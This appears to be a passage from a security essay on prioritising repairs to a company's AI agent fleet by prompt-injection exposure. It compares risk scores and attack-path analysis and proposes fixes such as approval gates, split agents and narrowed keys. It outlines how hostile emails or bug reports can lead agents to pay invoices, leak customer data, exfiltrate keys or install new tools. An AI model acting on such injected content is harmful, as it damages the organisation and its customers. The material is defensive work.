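Public collections of incidents probably underrepresent quiet data leaks relative to deletions, because leaks are much harder to notice. A company learns within minutes that its database has gone, but it may not notice that an agent has sent one customer's record to a stranger. The collections also mix different kinds of event. OWASP's (2025) list for the second quarter of that year includes both documented attacks and researchers' findings, and one entry is a deepfake voice scam against banks, which has little to do with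 how exposed a company's own agents are.

A complete list of incidents still wouldn't show how much the counted features raise the risk, because it would leave out the exposed agents that never had an incident. Let $s$ be the share of compromised agents that were in the overlap, and $p$ the share of all agents that are in it. The rate of compromise inside the overlap, divided by the rate outside it, is

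$$\frac{s\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-s)}.$$

Suppose nine out of ten compromised agents were in the overlap. If half of all agents are in it, those agents are nine times as likely to be compromised as the rest, but if 90% are in it, they are only as likely as the rest. Incident reports give some idea of $s$, the share of compromised agents in the overlap, but there is no good public figure for $p$, the share of all agents in it.

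AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* cites an IBM figure that 92% of organisations that had an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls. This figure has the same gap. If 80% of all organisations lack them, a breach is about 2.9 times as likely without controls as with them. If 92% of all organisations lack them, the controls make no visible difference.

Help Net Security reports that Spain's data protection authority, describing the first breach by an autonomous agent reported to it, rightly cautioned that one notification can't establish a statistical trend. The agent was the attacker in that case, so the number of agents the victim itself ran might have had no bearing on the breach.

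Hindsight makes the counts look better than they are. Anyone who has read about the Cline attack would rank the bug-report agent as a top concern. But a reviewer in January would have seen a temporary machine and a token that couldn't change code, and might have concluded that the shell was safely contained. The table above has the same problem because its classifications come from reports that explain what went wrong.

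A fairer test would have reviewers classify agents without knowing which ones later had incidents. The organisation could give them the pre-incident configurations of agents that had incidents, mixed with configurations of similar agents that didn't. If the agents with incidents fell in the overlap more often than the others, the count would have some predictive value. The organisation would need dated copies of its inventory, because a record updated after an incident would reveal the outcome.

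## Turning counts into an order of repair

Suppose the company with the invented fleet of eight agents has time for one repair this week. Three of its agents are in the overlap ($J = 3$), and an attacker could use their credentials to reach the permissions of five ($R = 5$). The company could rank its agents by their separate counts or by a combined score. It could also rank possible changes by how many paths from outside content to a harmful write each one cuts. For this fleet, the methods don't all put the same repair first.

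### Ranking agents by their separate counts

A1, the support agent, comes first on any sensible reading of the counts. It reads outside content, has two ungated write tools and shares its key, K1, with two other agents, and no other agent exceeds it on any of these measures. A3, the invoice agent, comes next. It also uses K1 but has only one ungated write tool. A5, the coding agent, ranks below A3 because it has the same number of ungated write tools but shares its key, K3, with only one other agent.

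The obvious first repair is therefore to gate A1's two tools, which lowers $J$ to 2 but leaves $R$ at 5. A3 still reads outside content, has an ungated tool and holds K1, so the permissions of A1 and the HR agent, A4, are still within reach. Gating A5's one tool would cut $R$ to 3 by removing A5 and the IT operations agent, A8, from the count, because A5 is the only agent in the overlap that holds K3.

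Separate counts are still a good way to choose which agents to review, since they show why each agent is on the list. But they don't show how repairing one agent affects the others, and they produce ties. If 80 agents each have an outside feed and one ungated tool, and the company can repair ten, the counts give it no basis for choosing which ten.

### Combined scores

Adding up one agent's counts has the same weakness as adding up a whole fleet's. If each agent scored one point for an outside feed, one for each ungated write tool and one for each other agent that shares its key, A4, A5 and A8 would all score 3, although only A5 reads outside content.

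The AgentRiskBOM format comes with a more careful score, out of 100. Dutta and Moharir calculate it from six inputs:

- how much the agent does without a person;
- the risk tier of its most powerful tool;
- the sensitivity of its data;
- its external exposure;
- how long its memory lasts;
- weak governance, such as missing approval gates, missing logs, no emergency stop or overly broad credentials.

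The 13 open-source agents scored 53.5 on average, and the highest, AutoGPT, scored 71. One agent was in the "High" band and none were in "Low" or "Critical", so the other 12 were all in the two bands between "Low" and "High". Those bands would be little help to a company deciding which of the 12 to repair first.

Dutta and Moharir also scored the agents with a second formula that uses penalties and different weights. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 13 agents, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The two formulas gave the same label to only six of the 13 agents (46%).

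Even a correlation of 1 would show only that the formulas agree, not that either is accurate. Both use the same records, so an error in a record can distort both scores. To test accuracy, researchers would have to compare the scores with what later happened to the agents. Dutta and Moharir don't claim to have done this, and call the score a triage signal rather than a certification. None of the six inputs records which other agents hold the same key, so the score doesn't reflect that K1 is still exposed through A3 after the company has repaired A1.

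OWASP has its own scoring system for agents, called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. It builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. An assessor takes a flaw's CVSS score, $C$, and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including autonomy, the power of its tools, lasting memory and the ability to modify itself. If the factors add up to $S$, then

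$$\text{AIVSS} = \Bigl[C + (10 - C)\cdot\frac{S}{10}\cdot T\Bigr]\cdot M.$$

$T$ is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if nobody has. $M$ is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 5 and a published demonstration, in an agent whose factors add up to 6, scores 7.9 without protections and 5.3 with strong ones.

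The agent's factors can greatly narrow the differences between flaws' scores. In an agent whose factors add up to 8, demonstrated flaws with CVSS scores of 2 and 9 would score 8.2 and 9.8. A company with many such agents would find nearly all their flaws rated high or critical.

The formula also needs a flaw to start from. A support agent that reads strangers' emails and can issue refunds without a check may have no flaw in the usual sense. An assessor could treat the missing check as the flaw, but would then have to choose its severity, and that choice would determine much of the ranking.

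Two of OWASP's rules are useful even without the formula. Scores shouldn't be averaged, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Assessors should also assume protections are weak until someone has shown that they work. OWASP calls the 0.67 for strong protections provisional because it comes from agreement among the designers rather than from data.

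### What severity scores predicted for software flaws

There is no large public record of exploited flaws in agents, as there is for software. The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited software vulnerabilities, and researchers can check scores against it.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) points out that the designers of CVSS never meant its base score to measure overall risk. The payment card industry still required companies to fix every flaw scoring above 4.0, and in 2019 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to fix those rated high or critical. Yet *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) had found that flaws with high scores were only about 10 percentage points more likely to be exploited than flaws with low scores.

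The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days, based on evidence such as published attack code and online discussion. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) presents a later version and describes daily updates for all published flaws.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared the two systems as a busy security team might use them. They took 38,368 flaws published in 2025, reconstructed their scores as of 30 days after publication, and listed the top 5% under each system. Forty of the flaws entered CISA's catalogue in the following 180 days. The EPSS list included 16 of them and the CVSS list five, while a random 5% would have included two on average. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, the EPSS list included three of the 11 that entered the catalogue and the CVSS list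 four, too few to tell which system is better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that entered the catalogue were on neither list.

Ties were a large part of the problem for CVSS. It gave 3,743 of the 2025 flaws a score of exactly 9.8, but the list had room for only 1,678 of them after the higher-scoring flaws. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places by publication date, so publication date determined 87% of the list. Depending on which tied flaws were chosen, CVSS could have caught from three to nine.

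Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) found in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* that fewer than 20% of the known exploited flaws they examined had ever reached an EPSS probability of 50% before entering the catalogue. But a flaw can rank near the top with a much lower probability if most others are close to zero. One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data had a probability of only 3.5% a week after publication, which put it in the top 5%, and CISA later added it to the catalogue. EPSS therefore seems more useful for ranking flaws than for flagging those above a fixed probability.

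Koscinski and colleagues also compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws and found almost no agreement beyond chance. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the systems measure different things, but a team that switches systems may end up with very different priorities.

One of the four, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. CISA's version considers whether attackers already use the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. The tree leads to one of four instructions, from "Track" (repair on the normal schedule) to "Act" (repair as soon as possible). OWASP is working on an SSVC companion to its agent scores.

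A decision tree lets people see which answer put an agent at the top. An equivalent of EPSS for agents would be more valuable, but somebody would first have to record whether attackers later used each exposed agent. Until then, a high exposure score is closer to a CVSS score than to a probability. Any company that ranks agents by exposure score should write down how it breaks ties, since that rule may determine most of the order.

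### Ranking changes by the paths they cut

The third method ranks changes instead of agents. It maps what can control what in the fleet, then finds the changes that would cut an attacker off from the largest part of it.

Microsoft researchers tried this on ordinary computer networks. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studied attacks that start on one machine, use the logins of whoever is signed in there to take over others, and repeat. The researchers' program mapped the machines, accounts and permission groups in an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, then proposed small sets of permission changes that would break up the map. An administrator accepted or rejected each change, and the program learned from those decisions which kinds were acceptable.

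After a few hours of an administrator's work, the number of machines from which an attacker could reach a large part of the organisation fell by 96%. The program also did much better than methods that looked only at each machine's own features. The result comes from analysing one organisation's settings, not from real attacks, but $R$ is the same kind of measure.

More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) compares treating ten findings from a simulated break-in as a list with treating them as a set of attack paths. An easy repair at the entry point left parallel paths open, while repairing a step shared by many paths cut more of them. *AgentLens* (2026) maps an agent's internal workflow from outside inputs to security-critical operations, and treats guardrails as conditions that an attack must satisfy or bypass.

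In the fleet of eight, we can define a *route* as an agent in the overlap paired with an agent whose permissions it can reach, possibly itself. A1 and A3 can each reach the permissions of A1, A3 and A4, and A5 can reach its own and A8's, so there are eight routes.

| Repair | $J$ | $R$ | Routes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Gate A1's two tools | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gate A3's one tool | 2 | 5 | 5 |
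| Gate A5's one tool | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Replace K1 with three narrow keys | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gate A1's and A3's three tools | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gate all four tools of A1, A3 and A5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the single repairs, gating A5 leaves the lowest $R$, but splitting K1 closes the most routes. The split removes only A4 from $R$, because outside content still reaches A1 and A3 directly. $R$ is the better guide if an attacker needs only one working route to each target. The number of routes matters more if each route is unreliable, because closing three out of four then makes the attack less likely to succeed. An organisation should decide whether it is trying to reduce $R$ or the number of routes before it ranks the repairs.

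Always choosing the largest immediate drop in $R$ can also waste effort. After gating A5, the best single step is to split K1, which lowers $R$ from 3 to 2. Gating either A1 or A3 alone would leave $R$ at 3, but gating both would bring it to 0 without any change to the keys. Comparing small sets of changes as well as single ones can reveal such options.

The split still has some value as a second line of defence. If the company gates all four tools and A1's gates later fail, $R$ rises to 3 with K1 shared but only to 1 with separate keys.

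The order of repair also depends on how much work each change takes. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) describes algorithms that choose which permissions to revoke with a fixed amount of work. If an administrator needs an hour to audit and revoke one permission, and has an eight-hour day, the algorithms look for the best eight to revoke. A fleet of several hundred agents may need software like this, but a spreadsheet is enough for eight agents.

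### Adding consequence

All these figures give equal weight to a payment and a ticket edit. Suppose A3's ungated tool pays invoices, A4's can change salaries, and A8's can create administrator accounts, while A1's ungated tools only edit tickets and send replies, and A5's can change only test code. The permissions of A3, A4 and A8 would then be worth protecting first, and an attacker can reach all three at the start.

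Gating A5 protects A8. Splitting K1 protects A4, as long as A1's and A3's new keys don't permit salary changes. The split and a gate on A3's payment tool together protect the payments. These two gates and the key split put all the serious permissions out of reach and leave $J$ and $R$ at 1.

Gating all four tools would bring both counts to 0, but it would also require a check on every reply the support agent sends, which might remove most of the benefit of having the agent. The company may well prefer to leave A1 in the overlap, although a manipulated A1 could still email one customer's order details to another. Letting A1 see only the orders of the customer who wrote in could reduce that danger.

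If the company has time for only one repair, a payment limit may be the right one, even though it leaves $R$ at 5. It should enforce the limit on the account behind K1, so that the limit applies whichever agent uses the key.

OpenAI advises security chiefs to rank agents by what they can affect, which actions they can complete without another decision, and how hard the effects are to reverse. A company could sort writes into three classes, such as "serious and hard to reverse", "reversible with effort" and "easy to reverse". It would deal first with the agents in the overlap that can reach a write in the worst class, and use $R$ to order the repairs within each class. If agents are still tied, the ones whose models have the weakest record against injection could go first. Three classes are crude, but two reviewers are more likely to agree on them than on whether a tool is a 6 or a 7.

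### Repairs, their costs and how to check them

**Retiring the agent** is often the easiest repair, because some agents do no useful work. Token Security's figures on unused chatbots suggest there may be many such agents. Staff who rely on a retired agent may move its work to a tool that isn't in the inventory. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations, so a reviewer should check that nothing is running and then try the agent's old tokens, which should fail.

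**Removing a feed** takes an agent out of the overlap only if no other feed remains. The agent also loses the information that feed provided. To check the repair, someone can send a harmless message containing an unusual phrase through the old channel, then search for the phrase in the agent's context over the next few weeks. The search should include notes and tickets written by other agents.

**Splitting an agent in two** separates the reading from the writing. One half of the support agent could read each email and pass on only an order number and one of five request types. The other half would edit the ticket without seeing the email. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security vendor Sophos, that this protection depends on a very tight interface between the two halves. If the reading half passes on a summary in its own words, the writing half is outside-fed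 again.

Even with a tight interface, a hostile email could make the reader choose the wrong request type, so every request type it can choose must be safe. The company also has two agents to maintain, and the writer can no longer respond to anything unusual in an email. Testers can check the split by sending emails that contain instructions and confirming that only permitted values reach the writer.

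McKerchar estimates that adding a human approval gate delays an action by seconds to minutes, and someone has to be available to approve it. Because frequent prompts tire people, he recommends automatically approving safe, frequent actions and requiring human approval only for rare, irreversible ones.

OpenAI recommends testing both normal use and realistic failures at the point where the control applies. For a daily payment limit of £500, a tester could try one payment of £501, then several smaller ones that total £501, then the same payments through the agent's shell if it has one. An ordinary £40 refund should still go through.

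**Narrowing or separating credentials** takes investigation, because someone has to find out what each agent uses its key for. An executive at the identity vendor Orchid describes an onboarding agent connected to HR, payroll, ticketing and other systems, whose permissions grow well beyond its original job. Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026) reports his advice to compare what the company approved with what the agent does. An agent may need some permissions only once a year, so a necessary permission can look unused in a month of logs. After the change, a tester should try a forbidden action with each new key and confirm that the old key no longer works.

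A related repair hides the key from the agent by having a separate program hold it and add it to the agent's requests. McKerchar warns that an agent that can still choose the web address may send the request, key included, to an attacker's server. Tools with a fixed form prevent this, but someone has to define each one and the agent can't improvise. He suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive connections. Hiding a shared key doesn't lower $R$, but it can greatly reduce what an attacker could do.

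The agent must not be able to undo whichever repair the company chooses. McKerchar advises companies to stop agents from installing their own tools without review. Otherwise a single prompt injection could make an agent install a new write tool after the company has restricted the old one.

### When the counts become targets

If managers have to lower $J$ by the end of the quarter, some will make changes that lower it without making anything safer. They needn't be dishonest, since most of these changes look like ordinary tidying up.

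Merging agents is the simplest way to lower the counts without reducing exposure. If the company combined A1 and A3 into one agent, $J$ would fall from 3 to 2 and $R$ from 5 to 4, but a customer's email would go straight to an agent that can pay invoices. The number of ungated write tools held by outside-fed agents would stay at 4, so a company should report that number beside $J$. It should also recalculate the previous quarter's counts as if the agents had already been merged, so that the merger doesn't show up as an improvement.

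Combining tools can lower the tool count in the same way. Reorganising can't as easily shrink a list of the serious actions that agents that read outside content can complete unchecked, such as "pay an invoice" or "create an account".

Nominal approvals are another easy way to lower the count. A team could add a confirmation button to 40 agents in a week and report 40 fewer in the overlap, even if staff approve everything. To counter this, the organisation can count a gate only if it has passed a test within, say, the past six months. It can test human approvals with planted requests, and report $J$ with and without those approvals to show how much of a fall depends on them.

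Better discovery makes an improving company look worse. Suppose 60 agents are in the overlap at the start of the year. The company repairs 20 of them, discovers 30 exposed agents that were already running and deploys five new ones. The count rises to 75, whereas a manager who had stopped looking for unlisted agents would have reported a fall to 45.

Reporting inventory coverage beside every count helps prevent this. If coverage rose from 60% to 90% over the same year, and the missing agents resembled the known ones, the true overlap fell from about 100 to about 83. That assumption is shaky, so the company should also split the change into agents repaired, discovered, newly deployed and reclassified. Managers can then get credit for the 20 repairs without being punished for the 30 discoveries.

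Coverage can become a target too, because a team that estimates its own has a reason to check the departments it already knows well. Someone outside the team should choose the departments for the spot check at random, and the team shouldn't know which ones until the check begins.
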